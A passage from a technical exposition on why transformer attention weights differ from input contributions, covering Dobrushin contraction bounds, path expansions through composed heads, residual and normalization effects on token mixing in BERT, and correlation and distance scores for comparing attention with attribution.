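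The bound holds because turning $\alpha$ into $\beta$ requires moving a total weight of $D(\alpha,\beta)$, and moving weight from position $p$ to position $q$ replaces some of row $p$ of $M$ with the same amount of row $q$. These rows are at most $\kappa(M)$ apart. The bound also compounds over layers, because the coefficient of a product of such matrices is never larger than the product of their coefficients (Rola, 2026, *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*).

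For the matrix $P$ in the example, $\kappa(P)=0.55$. A head that gives A 90% of its weight and the other two tokens 5% each has an attention row 0.85 away from the original head's. Their input contributions are 0.468 apart after one mixing layer, 0.257 after two and about 0.001 after eleven, the number of layers below a head at the top of BERT-base. The distance is multiplied by exactly 0.55 at each layer, so the bound holds with equality here.

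The contraction also limits how well attention can match input contribution. If both heads' input contributions stayed close to their attention weights, they would remain far apart, which the bound rules out. By the triangle inequality,

$$D(\alpha,\alpha M)+D(\beta,\beta M)\ge\big(1-\kappa(M)\big)D(\alpha,\beta).$$

With two mixing layers, the two gaps in the example must total at least 0.593, and they are 0.525 and 0.240, which total 0.765. When heads have different attention patterns, strong mixing therefore forces attention and attribution to disagree in at least some of them, but they can still agree in any single head. For example, a head with weights of 0.556, 0.244 and 0.200 has the same input contribution at every depth, because multiplying this row by $P$ leaves it unchanged. Agreement in one head is therefore no evidence that the layers below have mixed little.

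There is an upper limit too. The gap for a head can't exceed the share of other tokens in the vectors it reads, averaged with its attention weights:

$$D(\alpha,\alpha M)\le\sum_k\alpha_k(1-M_{kk}).$$

For the original head and one mixing layer, this gives 0.388, and the actual gap is 0.350. Large gaps are possible in BERT, where Brunner and colleagues measured a median own-token share of only 30.6% after the first layer.

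The row that all the others approach need not weight the tokens equally. In the example it is (0.556, 0.244, 0.200), with the most weight on A because the other positions take so much from it. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, show that when the Dobrushin coefficient is small, every row lies close to the average of all rows. They applied this result to transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. The contraction strengthened with depth, and the common row differed between trained and randomly initialized models. Biccari and colleagues warn that nearly identical rows alone are not evidence of learning, since multiplying the matrices can produce them in an untrained model.

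Depth doesn't guarantee contraction either. If two groups of tokens exchange nothing, rows from different groups share no tokens, and the coefficient stays at 1 however many layers there are. BERT's first layers come close to this with two-segment inputs. Pascual and colleagues found heads that attended mainly within one segment, and their input contributions kept the same block shape up to layer 4 because mixing had mostly stayed inside the segments. The blocks disappeared in deeper layers.

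In a decoder-only model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its row is always $(1,0,\dots,0)$. The coefficient then depends mainly on how much weight the other positions give the first token. If that weight stays substantial in every layer, all the rows approach $(1,0,\dots,0)$ as layers are stacked.

In large models the bound can be very loose. Rola tested DINOv2, an image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens, and represented the residual connection by averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity. Over 512 images, the bound from multiplying the layers' coefficients averaged 0.44 for the small version, 0.36 for the base version and 0.065 for the large one. The combined matrices, once averaged over the images, had coefficients of only 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. Part of the difference arises because an average is smoother than the individual patterns. The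 rest arises because the coefficient of a product of matrices is usually smaller than the product of their separate coefficients.

### Paths and composed heads

The scalar model gives the total contribution of each token, but not the heads through which it arrives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, recover this information by expanding the computation into paths. Their method applies to attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward blocks. Leave out normalization and biases for now, and write $W_{OV}^h$ for the product of head $h$'s output and value matrices. After one layer, the hidden vector at position $k$ is

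$$e_k^1=e_k^0+\sum_h\sum_i\alpha_{ki}^h\,W_{OV}^h\,e_i^0 .$$

A head $g$ in layer 2 sums the vectors $W_V^g e_k^1$ with its own weights. With all attention weights frozen, the derivative of its output is

$$\frac{\partial o_j^g}{\partial e_i^0}=\alpha_{ji}^g\,W_V^g+\sum_h\Big(\sum_k\alpha_{jk}^g\,\alpha_{ki}^h\Big)W_V^g\,W_{OV}^h .$$

The term $\alpha_{ji}^gW_V^g$ comes from the direct path. The residual connection carries token $i$'s embedding past layer 1, and head $g$ reads it at its original position. Every other term comes from a path through one head $h$ in layer 1. The number in brackets is an entry of the product of the two heads' attention matrices, so the pair acts like a single head with that product as its attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

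Suppose head $g$ at "flooded" gives "bank" a weight of 0.81 and "river" only 0.04, and an earlier head at "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.70. The composed head then gives "river" a weight of at least 0.57. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggest that a model may not need heads that attend two tokens back, since two previous-token heads in succession have the same effect.

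In a deeper model, a path goes through one head or skips the layer each time. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved the same decomposition for any depth and counted the paths. With $H$ heads per layer, $L$ layers contain

$$\binom{L}{m}H^m$$

paths that use exactly $m$ heads. In an attention-only model with BERT-base's dimensions, a head in layer 12 has 11 layers below it, each with 12 heads. About 1.8 trillion paths lead up to it. Of these, 132 use exactly one head and only one uses none. The head's own attention weight for a token is the coefficient of the path that uses no earlier head, and every other path also depends on weights from the layers below. The number of paths is a poor guide to their influence, however. Dong and colleagues found that long paths quickly lose the differences between tokens, and concluded that networks with residual connections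 rely heavily on short ones.

The expansion still holds with layer normalization if the standard deviation it divides by is also frozen. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale and offset are fixed operations that can be merged into the neighbouring matrices. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every path through that normalization by the same number, which varies with the input. If this number stays at its recorded value, the output is a linear function of the token embeddings apart from a constant, and the paths add up to it exactly. But paths through different layers go through different normalizations, so Elhage and colleagues caution that their sizes are hard to compare. Feed-forward blocks are a more serious obstacle because they apply a nonlinear function to the sum of all incoming paths.

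Elhage and colleagues also measured how much composed heads contribute to the predictions of a small two-layer decoder. They ran the model once to record its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and no head outputs added to the hidden vectors, which left only the direct path from embedding to prediction. In each later run, they added the head outputs saved from the previous run, so paths could pass through one more head. The drop in prediction error between runs measures what the longer paths add. Paths through two heads added little in this model, but Elhage and colleagues expected that composed heads might matter much more in larger models. They later corrected a separate diagram of interactions between heads, which had understated composition.

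### Where the scalar model fails

Real contributions are vectors and can cancel, which the scalar model misses because it gives each path a non-negative share. In the three-token example, with single-entry vectors, the mixing layer could add A to the vector at C with a factor of −0.25 instead of 0.25. The mixing matrix would stay the same because norms ignore signs. If a head then puts a weight of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on C, token A reaches it through A's position with a strength of $0.25\times0.80=0.200$ and through C's position with a strength of $-0.75\times0.25\approx-0.188$. These nearly cancel, so the gradient gives A an input contribution of 0.02, while the scalar model gives it 0.39.

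Trained models may use such cancellation. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to their own position and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They suggest that these heads delete information that earlier layers had stored. A scalar model would treat this writing as further use of the token.

Normalizing the rows of $M$ also discards each hidden vector's overall sensitivity to the input. Suppose the vector at A is ten times as sensitive as those at B and C. The original head's weight of 0.05 on A then acts like a weight of 0.50, and after a single mixing layer A leads C by 0.44 to 0.41. With equal sensitivities, C would lead by 0.55 to 0.28.

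Direction also matters, because a head's value matrix responds to only some of the directions in a hidden vector. If an earlier head $h$ writes "river" into the vector at "bank" along directions that head $g$'s value matrix $W_V^g$ maps to zero, the product $W_V^gW_{OV}^h$ is zero and the composed head contributes nothing. The hidden vector at "bank" still contains "river", so measuring the mixture in the hidden vectors and then multiplying by attention weights would overstate the contribution of "river". Differentiating the head output directly accounts for signs, sizes and directions.

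Under the scalar model, a coefficient of 0.0022 for the large version of DINOv2 implies that its patches all end up with nearly the same mixture of the input. Rola points out that this can't describe DINOv2's actual hidden vectors, because they support tasks such as labelling each pixel and estimating depth, which require the patches to stay distinct. Something outside the attention matrices must keep them distinct, and Rola's candidates are the value matrices, normalization, the feed-forward blocks and the learned strengths of the residual branches.

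### Attention patterns that change with the input

Freezing the attention patterns removes another route by which a token can affect a head. An earlier head can change the keys and queries of a later one, and so change where it attends. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of this in induction heads, which repeat sequences that have occurred before. If a text contains "river bank" and later "river" again, an induction head at the second "river" attends to "bank" because an earlier head has copied "river" into the vector at "bank", where it affects the key.

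With the attention patterns frozen, the induction head's output depends on "bank" but may not depend on the first "river" at all. Yet replacing that "river" would make the head attend somewhere else. The complete Jacobian includes this dependence through the softmax path in every layer, but the gradient through that path shrinks when one attention weight is close to 1.

Attention patterns that change between layers can also speed up mixing. Dong and colleagues analysed attention-only models without residual connections. As hidden vectors become more alike, so do their queries, and therefore the rows of the attention matrix. The next layer then mixes the tokens more thoroughly than it would with a fixed matrix. Dong and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the size of the weights, the hidden vectors approach a common vector at a cubic rate. By their rule of thumb, shrinking the differences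 between vectors a thousandfold takes only two or three layers at a cubic rate, compared with about a dozen at a linear rate.

*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports a similar effect in a trained transformer, where the rows of products of attention matrices converged to one another faster than they did for randomly generated matrices. Contraction estimates based on independent matrices can therefore understate how quickly attention alone mixes tokens. Residual connections work against this mixing because one path skips every head and carries each token's embedding upward unchanged. Dong and colleagues showed that, with suitable weights, this path can preserve the differences between tokens at any depth.

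## Residual connections, normalization and feed-forward blocks: how fast tokens mix

How much attention weights differ from input contributions depends on how much each layer changes the vectors it receives. A residual connection slows mixing by adding a position's old vector to the attention heads' output. It also carries earlier mixtures to later layers, because the old vector may already contain information from other tokens.

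Suppose each layer keeps 80% of the vector at a position and takes 20% from elsewhere. In layer 1, "bank" takes its 20% from "river", and in layer 2 it takes 20% from the still unmixed vector at "flooded". The vector at "bank" is then 64% "bank", 16% "river" and 20% "flooded". No head at "bank" attended to "river" in layer 2, but any later head that attends to "bank" still picks up some of it. In terms of the mixing matrix, row $j$ changes from one layer to the next as

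$$M_j^{l}=(1-r_j)\,M_j^{l-1}+r_j\sum_{i\neq j}a_{ji}\,M_i^{l-1},$$

where $r_j$ is the share that position $j$ takes from other positions and $a_{ji}$ divides that share among them. The first term preserves row $j$, including any mixture it already describes.

### Splitting the attention block into contributions

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found a way to estimate $r_j$ in a trained model. They split the output of BERT's attention block, which consists of the heads, the first residual connection and the first layer normalization, into one vector per input position. Before normalization this is simple, because the output is already a sum:

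$$y_j=e_j+\sum_i\sum_h\alpha_{ji}^h f^h(e_i),\qquad f^h(e)=W_O^h\big(W_V^h e+b_V^h\big).$$

Holding the standard deviation at its recorded value, as in the path expansion, makes normalization linear apart from a constant, so it splits in the same way. If $y=\sum_i u_i$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\sum_i g_y(u_i)+\beta,\qquad g_y(u)=\gamma\odot\frac{u-m(u)}{s(y)} .$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and offset, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Grouping the terms by origin gives a context part and a preserved part:

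$$c_j=\sum_{i\neq j}g_{y_j}\Big(\sum_h\alpha_{ji}^hf^h(e_i)\Big),\qquad p_j=g_{y_j}(e_j)+g_{y_j}\Big(\sum_h\alpha_{jj}^hf^h(e_j)\Big).$$

The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

$$r_j=\frac{\lVert c_j\rVert}{\lVert c_j\rVert+\lVert p_j\rVert}.$$

Dividing by $s(y_j)$ scales both parts equally, so it doesn't change the ratio, but the learned scale can. Suppose the preserved part is $(3,-3,0,0)$ and the context part is $(0,0,1,-1)$ before normalization, so the ratio is 0.25. A learned scale of $(1,1,0.5,0.5)$ lowers the ratio to 0.14, and one of $(0.5,0.5,1,1)$ raises it to 0.40. Layer normalization can therefore increase or decrease the relative contribution of context, depending on which entries contain each part.

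The split describes what the output is made of, given the attention weights and the standard deviation that the model computed. A gradient also includes the effect of a change in the standard deviation:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(y)}{\partial y}=\frac{1}{s(y)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-\tfrac1d\hat y\hat y^\top\Big),\qquad \hat y=\frac{y-m(y)}{s(y)} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. The last term cancels any change along $\hat y$, because normalization undoes a change that only lengthens the vector. Context that points in this direction adds to the mixing ratio, but the gradient with respect to its size is zero.

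### How much BERT's attention blocks mix

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a similar encoder with a different training recipe, on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. They calculated the share of context at each position in each layer, adding one component at a time:

| Components included | BERT-base, mean | BERT-base, range | RoBERTa-base, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
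| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 45.0–100.0% | 95.8% |
| Weighted value vectors | 85.2% | 4.9–100.0% | 84.4% |
| Value vectors and residual connection | 22.3% | 2.0–65.7% | 19.6% |
| The same with layer normalization | 18.8% | 1.3–61.3% | 16.2% |

About four fifths of a position's new vector comes from its old one, although an attention map makes it look as if nearly everything comes from other positions. The means are also well below the even split between attention and residual connection that Abnar and Zuidema's rollout assumes. They were stable across 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

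A ratio of 22.3% means that the context part is only 0.29 times as long as the preserved part. The ratio would be near 50% if the heads' combined output were as long as the old vector. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that it is lower because the value and output matrices shrink their input, by an estimated factor of 0.88 in BERT-base, and because the heads put much of their weight on tokens with short value vectors. The shrinking can't account for much, since a factor of 0.88 alone would leave the ratio at 47%. In RoBERTa-base the matrices even lengthen their input, by an estimated factor of 1.30, yet RoBERTa's mixing ratio is lower than BERT's. Averaging probably contributes too, because a weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves.

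Larger models mixed less in each layer. The ratio was 37.3% in BERT-tiny, which has two layers, and 14.9% in BERT-large, which has 24. But mixing accumulates across layers. If every layer preserves the same share, BERT-tiny keeps $0.627^2\approx0.39$ of a position's original content after its last layer, and BERT-large keeps $0.851^{24}\approx0.02$.

Kobayashi and colleagues point out that low ratios may also explain why other researchers could remove or flatten many heads' attention patterns with little loss of performance. But the ratio measures only length, and later layers can amplify a short context vector. BERT also seems to gather more context where prediction depends on it. In the middle and later layers, the ratio was 19–30% at masked tokens, which the model has to predict, compared with 15–20% overall.

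The final step, from 22.3% to 18.8%, includes only the first of the layer's two normalizations, so the resulting ratio may misrepresent what the complete layer passes on. Modarressi and colleagues found that the two normalizations have opposing outlier weights, so one tends to enlarge the entries that the other shrinks strongly. They traced contributions through all layers of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and compared the results with gradient-times-input scores. The rank correlation was 0.73 without normalization, −0.21 with only the first normalization, and 0.77 with both.

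### A token's share in its own hidden vector

Mixing appears much stronger when measured with gradients. Brunner and colleagues used Hidden Token Attribution to measure how much each token's embedding contributed to the hidden vector at the same position, using 408 sentence pairs from MRPC with an average of 58 tokens. The median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the first three layers, every token was the largest contributor to its own hidden vector. By layer 6, another token contributed more in 18% of cases, rising to 30% in the last two layers.

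Even so, the hidden vectors retain enough information to identify the token they started from. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a token's embedding from its hidden vector, then looked for the most similar embedding in the same input. They call a token identifiable if this search returns the right one. From the last layer, the linear map recovered 93% of tokens in inputs not used for training. Without the learned map, hidden vectors stayed close to their own embeddings up to about layer 4, after which the recovery rate declined steadily.

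The recovery rate can be high even when the share is small, because the search only has to pick the right token from a few dozen candidates. If the right token has a share of 10.7% and the other 57 split the rest evenly, each of them has only 1.6%. A linear map can also discard directions that carry mostly context and enlarge those that carry the original token. For example, if a model stores the original token in the first 100 entries of a hidden vector and context in the remaining 668, a map that reads only the first 100 recovers the token perfectly, however large the other entries are.

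The embeddings in this test also include a position vector, so part of the success could come from recovering the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, since earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Identifiability shows only that a hidden vector still contains its token. A head attending to that position may make little use of the token if the head's value matrix responds mainly to the context stored there.

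### Reconciling the two measurements

After one layer, a position's old vector is its token embedding, so a preserved share of about 81% seems to conflict with a gradient share of 30.6%. The choice of text probably doesn't explain the gap, because Kobayashi and colleagues found mean mixing ratios between 18.3% and 18.6% on three other datasets, with average lengths of 21 to 39 tokens. But the methods differ in scope, since Hidden Token Attribution also covers the feed-forward block, the second normalization and changes in the attention weights.

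The mixing ratio also adds the context vectors before taking the norm, so vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel. This cancellation does not occur in Hidden Token Attribution, which takes a separate norm for each token and then adds the norms.

An illustration shows how much this matters. Assume that 57 context tokens contribute vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, that their sum has length 0.188, and that the preserved part has length 0.812. By Pythagoras, each context vector has length $0.188/\sqrt{57}\approx0.025$, and the 57 separate lengths add up to $0.188\sqrt{57}\approx1.42$. The token's share is then

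$$\frac{0.812}{0.812+1.42}\approx0.36 .$$

The same vectors give a preserved share of 81% by one method and 36% by the other. With a mixing ratio of 23% instead of 18.8%, the second share would be 30.6%. The higher ratio is plausible for layer 1, because the ratio was higher in BERT's early layers than in its late ones. But real contributions are neither equal nor orthogonal, and the illustration uses contribution lengths in place of gradient norms.

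Gradient norms differ from those lengths because they don't reflect how short a value vector is. Kobayashi and colleagues' factor of 0.88 gives a rough estimate of the token's share in terms of gradients, if we leave out normalization and the feed-forward block, hold the attention weights fixed and use the Frobenius norm. The residual connection contributes an identity matrix with norm $\sqrt d$, and the heads' combined matrix has norm $0.88\sqrt d$. If all heads attend in the same way and put no weight on the token's own position, its share is $1/1.88$, or 53%. If each of the 12 heads attends to a different token, and their matrices are equally large and orthogonal, the separate norms add up to $0.88\sqrt{12}\sqrt d\approx3.05\sqrt d$, and the share is 25%. The measured 30.6% lies between the two.

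So the old vector can make up most of the new vector's length even when the new vector is more sensitive to the other tokens combined. The two methods still agree on which words mix more. Brunner and colleagues found that nouns, verbs and adjectives keep a larger share of their own vectors than determiners and prepositions do. Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent words had higher mixing ratios than rare ones in BERT-base, but the pattern disappeared or reversed in the smaller versions of BERT.

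Over several layers the preserved shares multiply. If each layer preserved the average of 0.812, the shares would compare with the gradient medians as follows:

| After layer | Preserved at every step | Median share by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
| 6 | 0.287 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 0.082 | 0.107 |

The two columns end close together, probably by coincidence, since they differ greatly in the first row. The first column counts only content that never left its position, but some of a token's content moves to other positions and later returns. If context came evenly from 57 other tokens, including this returned content would raise the final share from 8.2% to 9.4%.

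A low mixing ratio also limits how similar one layer can make the rows of the mixing matrix. If every position takes a share $r$ from other positions, any two rows of that layer's matrix differ by at least $1-2r$, so its Dobrushin coefficient is at least 0.62 for $r=0.188$. One layer therefore cannot remove the differences between positions, although twelve can remove most of them.

### Rank collapse without residual connections

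Without residual connections, these differences may not survive even one layer. If the hidden vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$ and all become equal, $X$ has rank 1, so researchers call this rank collapse. Dong and colleagues proved that attention alone leads to rank collapse. They measured how close a model is to it by finding the single vector $x$ that best approximates every row and calculating the relative size of the remainder, $X-\mathbf 1x^\top$.

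Dong and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT and XLNet on 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the differences between token representations shrank rapidly with depth in all three models. Feed-forward blocks did not seem to slow this, but Dong and colleagues cautioned that the blocks had been trained with residual connections and received very unfamiliar inputs without them. They expected the differences to shrink more slowly after retraining.

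A smaller experiment by Dong and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a single attention layer to move two points along two arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With vectors of 32 entries, the points drifted together instead of following their arcs. Adding a feed-forward block or a residual connection stopped or greatly slowed the drift. Widening the vectors to 128 entries had the same effect, which suggests that collapse also depends on the size of the weights.

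Residual connections help by creating short paths, which pass through few attention heads. In three trained six-layer models, Dong and colleagues isolated paths through different numbers of heads and tested how well each group predicted on its own. On a memorization task, paths through a single head reached an accuracy above 0.8, while long paths did little better than guessing. These models had only two or three heads per layer and solved artificial tasks, so the result may not hold for language models.

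*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that residual connections prevent collapse for all but exceptional weights, and cites conditions under which residual connections alone do not prevent it. It also distinguishes collapse with depth from collapse in width, which occurs within one attention layer as the input gets longer.

Some models with residual connections partially collapse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found groups of tokens in GPT-2 Medium, a decoder-only model, whose hidden vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, while other tokens stayed distinct. Such similarity is weak evidence of mixing, because adding the same constant vector to every token can also raise it. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding $(10,10)$ to both raises it to 0.995, even though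 each sum still depends on the same inputs as before.

Dong and colleagues also argue that layer normalization plays no role in rank collapse, because it multiplies the matrix of hidden vectors by another matrix, which cannot raise its rank. Their formula rescales each feature across tokens, whereas BERT rescales each token's vector separately. The argument about rank holds in both cases, but it doesn't establish how quickly the vectors approach one another. Normalization can still change the balance between a position's old content and its context, as in the example with different learned scales.

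### Feed-forward blocks

A feed-forward block can't mix a new token into a vector, but it can change the proportions of the tokens already there. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended their decomposition to measure this change in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023).

The obstacle is the nonlinear function $g$ between the block's two matrices, because $g$ of a sum is not the sum of the $g$'s. Kobayashi and colleagues divided its output using integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input. For one neuron that receives parts $u_1,\dots,u_n$ with sum $s$, the calculation simplifies. Since $g(0)=0$, token $i$ receives

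$$u_i\int_0^1g'(ts)\,dt=u_i\,\frac{g(s)}{s}.$$

Each neuron therefore multiplies all tokens' parts by the same factor, but the factor differs between neurons, so the tokens' overall proportions change. For example, suppose two neurons each output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. "Bank" contributes 2 to the first neuron and −3 to the second, and "river" contributes 1 to each. The sums are 3 and −2, so the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. Measured by vector length, the share of "river" rises from 28% to 33%.

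A plain gradient uses the slope at the actual input, while integrated gradients uses the average slope between a baseline and that input. The two can differ a lot. GELU, the nonlinear function in BERT, has a slope of almost zero at −0.75, but its average slope between 0 and −0.75 is 0.23. For a neuron at −0.75, the plain gradient therefore assigns the inputs almost no contribution, while integrated gradients assigns them nearly a quarter of their size.

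Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much a component changes the contributions between tokens as one minus the rank correlation between the token-to-token maps before and after it. The average change from the feed-forward network was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in the smallest GPT-2. In BERT, the largest changes were in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The feed-forward networks tended to amplify links between pieces of the same word and between words in a fixed expression. One of the researchers sorted these pairs by hand, so the categories are somewhat subjective. A rank correlation can't show whether total mixing went up or down.

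The rest of the layer undid much of this change. In most layers, the vector that the residual connection carried past the feed-forward network was more than twice as long as the network's output. The next normalization reduced the change further, because its learned scale tended to shrink the few entries where the feed-forward output was unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest scale, the average change fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost disappeared in GPT-2, falling to 0.02.

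### Normalization before or after the block

BERT normalizes after each residual connection, an arrangement called Post-Norm. GPT-2 normalizes the input to each block and leaves the residual sum alone, which is called Pre-Norm. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward block, the two arrangements are

$$\text{Post-Norm: } e'=\mathrm{LN}\big(e+F(e)\big),\qquad \text{Pre-Norm: } e'=e+F\big(\mathrm{LN}(e)\big).$$

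The difference affects how long old content lasts. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each of 24 blocks, two per layer for 12 layers, adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. With Pre-Norm, the sum grows to length $\sqrt{25}=5$, so the embedding is one fifth as long as the sum. The last block adds a vector of length 1 to one of length 4.9, which changes the direction only slightly. With Post-Norm, each normalization brings the sum back to length 1, which shrinks the embedding's part by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per block. After 24 blocks, the embedding's part has length about 0.0002.

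Neither BERT nor GPT-2 behaves exactly like this. BERT's attention blocks add vectors much shorter than their inputs, which preserves far more of the embedding, and a Pre-Norm model can learn to add longer vectors in later layers. Still, Kobayashi and colleagues found that GPT-2's feed-forward outputs were larger relative to the residual vector in early layers than in later ones, as one would expect if the residual sum grows with depth.

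*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) analyses how the two arrangements affect token similarity. Assuming that all pairs of tokens are equally correlated, it shows that attention in an untrained decoder-only model raises this similarity at every layer, while feed-forward blocks reduce it slightly. A Post-Norm network therefore starts training close to collapse. During training, the residual vectors grow longer, and RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root mean square, scales down the gradients that pass through it. The gradient that could make the tokens more distinct then shrinks exponentially as it passes back to earlier layers.

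The same scaling affects gradient attribution. In a Pre-Norm model, normalization makes a head less sensitive to changes at positions with long residual vectors. If two positions receive equal attention but one has a residual vector twice as long, the same change to the longer vector has roughly half the effect on the head's output, a difference the attention weights do not show.

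## Measuring the gap: scores of disagreement and the experiments on BERT

For each head and position, the softmax and Hidden Token Attribution each give a list of token shares that sum to one. To compare these lists across many heads, researchers reduce each pair to a single score, usually a correlation. The choice of score matters because a correlation can stay close to 1 while a third of the total share moves to different tokens.

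### Correlations and distances

Let $\alpha$ be a head's attention distribution and $c$ its input contribution, both over $n$ tokens. The average share in each list is $1/n$, so the Pearson correlation is

$$r(\alpha,c)=\frac{\sum_i(\alpha_i-\frac1n)(c_i-\frac1n)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\alpha_i-\frac1n)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(c_i-\frac1n)^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the two lists of scores follow a rising straight line, −1 when they follow a falling one, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The Spearman correlation uses the same formula with ranks in place of scores (*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, 2024). The Kendall correlation counts the pairs of tokens that both lists put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties.

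Total variation is the distance $D$ from the discussion of stacked layers, the share that has to move to turn one list into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both lists with their average $m=\frac12(\alpha+c)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,c)=\tfrac12\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_ic_i\ln\frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

It is 0 for identical lists and reaches its maximum, $\ln2\approx0.69$, when the lists have no token in common.

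The earlier three-token example shows how differently these scores behave. Its head gives tokens A, B and C weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and each layer below the head mixes the tokens further.

| Mixing layers | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
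| 3 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 11 | −0.60 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

After one layer, 35% of the total share has moved to other tokens, yet the Pearson correlation is 0.96 because C still has by far the largest share. The second layer moves only half as much, but A overtakes C and the correlation falls to 0.37.

Correlations do not detect uniform dilution of attention. Suppose mixing spreads a fraction $\lambda$ of the attention equally over all $n$ tokens, so that $c_i=(1-\lambda)\alpha_i+\lambda/n$. All three correlations are then exactly 1 for any $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda=0.9$, weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 become contributions of 0.39, 0.305 and 0.305. The total variation distance between the weights and contributions is 0.51, despite the perfect correlations.

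The opposite error occurs when the shares in each list are nearly equal. The lists (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) differ by a total variation of only 0.01, but their Pearson correlation is −0.5. A low correlation in a deep layer, where contributions may be almost even, can therefore come from very small differences.

Rank correlations are also sensitive to small differences among unimportant tokens. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example of a seven-word film review. Both methods score "great" far above the other words, at 1.00 and 0.80, but they rank the other six, which all score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. The Kendall correlation is −0.43 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues conclude that Pearson is the better measure of agreement. However, a single large score can determine a Pearson correlation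 almost by itself, as it does in this example. For a BERT head that puts most of its weight on the separator, the Pearson correlation mainly shows whether the separator also contributes the most.

Jukić and colleagues found higher agreement with Pearson than with Kendall across models and datasets, partly because the two measures are on different scales. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of $r$ corresponds to a Kendall correlation of $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$. In one of their comparisons on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the Pearson correlation was 0.54 and the Kendall correlation was 0.31. The formula gives 0.36, so most of the difference would appear even if no unimportant tokens disturbed the ranking. Attribution scores are not normally distributed, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to compare Kendall values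 from one experiment directly with Pearson values from another.

Cosine similarity has yet another scale because it doesn't subtract the mean. Two long, unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 because no entry is negative. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention with gradient-based importance on 10,000 test images. Most images had a Kendall correlation of only about 0.05 but a cosine similarity above 0.7. The high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show strong agreement, and the paper concluded that attention and importance were only weakly consistent.

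Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence detect the even dilution that correlations miss, but they don't show whether the ranking has changed. They also ignore how far a share moves, so moving it to the next word counts as much as moving it to the other end of the sentence. The earth mover's distance corrects this by multiplying each share moved by the distance it travels. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), which compares scores for visual saliency models, it was the only score that took distance into account, though it ranked the models much as several other scores did.

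### Length, position and chance

A given correlation is stronger evidence of agreement when the input is longer. Randomly shuffling one of two lists of $n$ token scores gives a Pearson or Spearman correlation that averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.45 for 6 tokens, 0.17 for 34 and 0.13 for 64. A correlation of 0.4 is unremarkable in a sentence of 6 tokens but unlikely to arise by chance in one of 64. Averaging over thousands of sentences removes most of this noise, so even a small mean correlation differs clearly from 0.

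It may still have little to do with the head. Many heads attend to nearby positions, and Brunner and colleagues found that in every layer of BERT they examined, the closest neighbours contribute most to a hidden vector. Two lists that both favour nearby tokens correlate even if they have nothing else in common. A partial correlation can remove this shared preference. If $r_{\alpha c}$ is the correlation between attention and contribution, and $r_{\alpha z}$ and $r_{cz}$ are their correlations with closeness $z$, then

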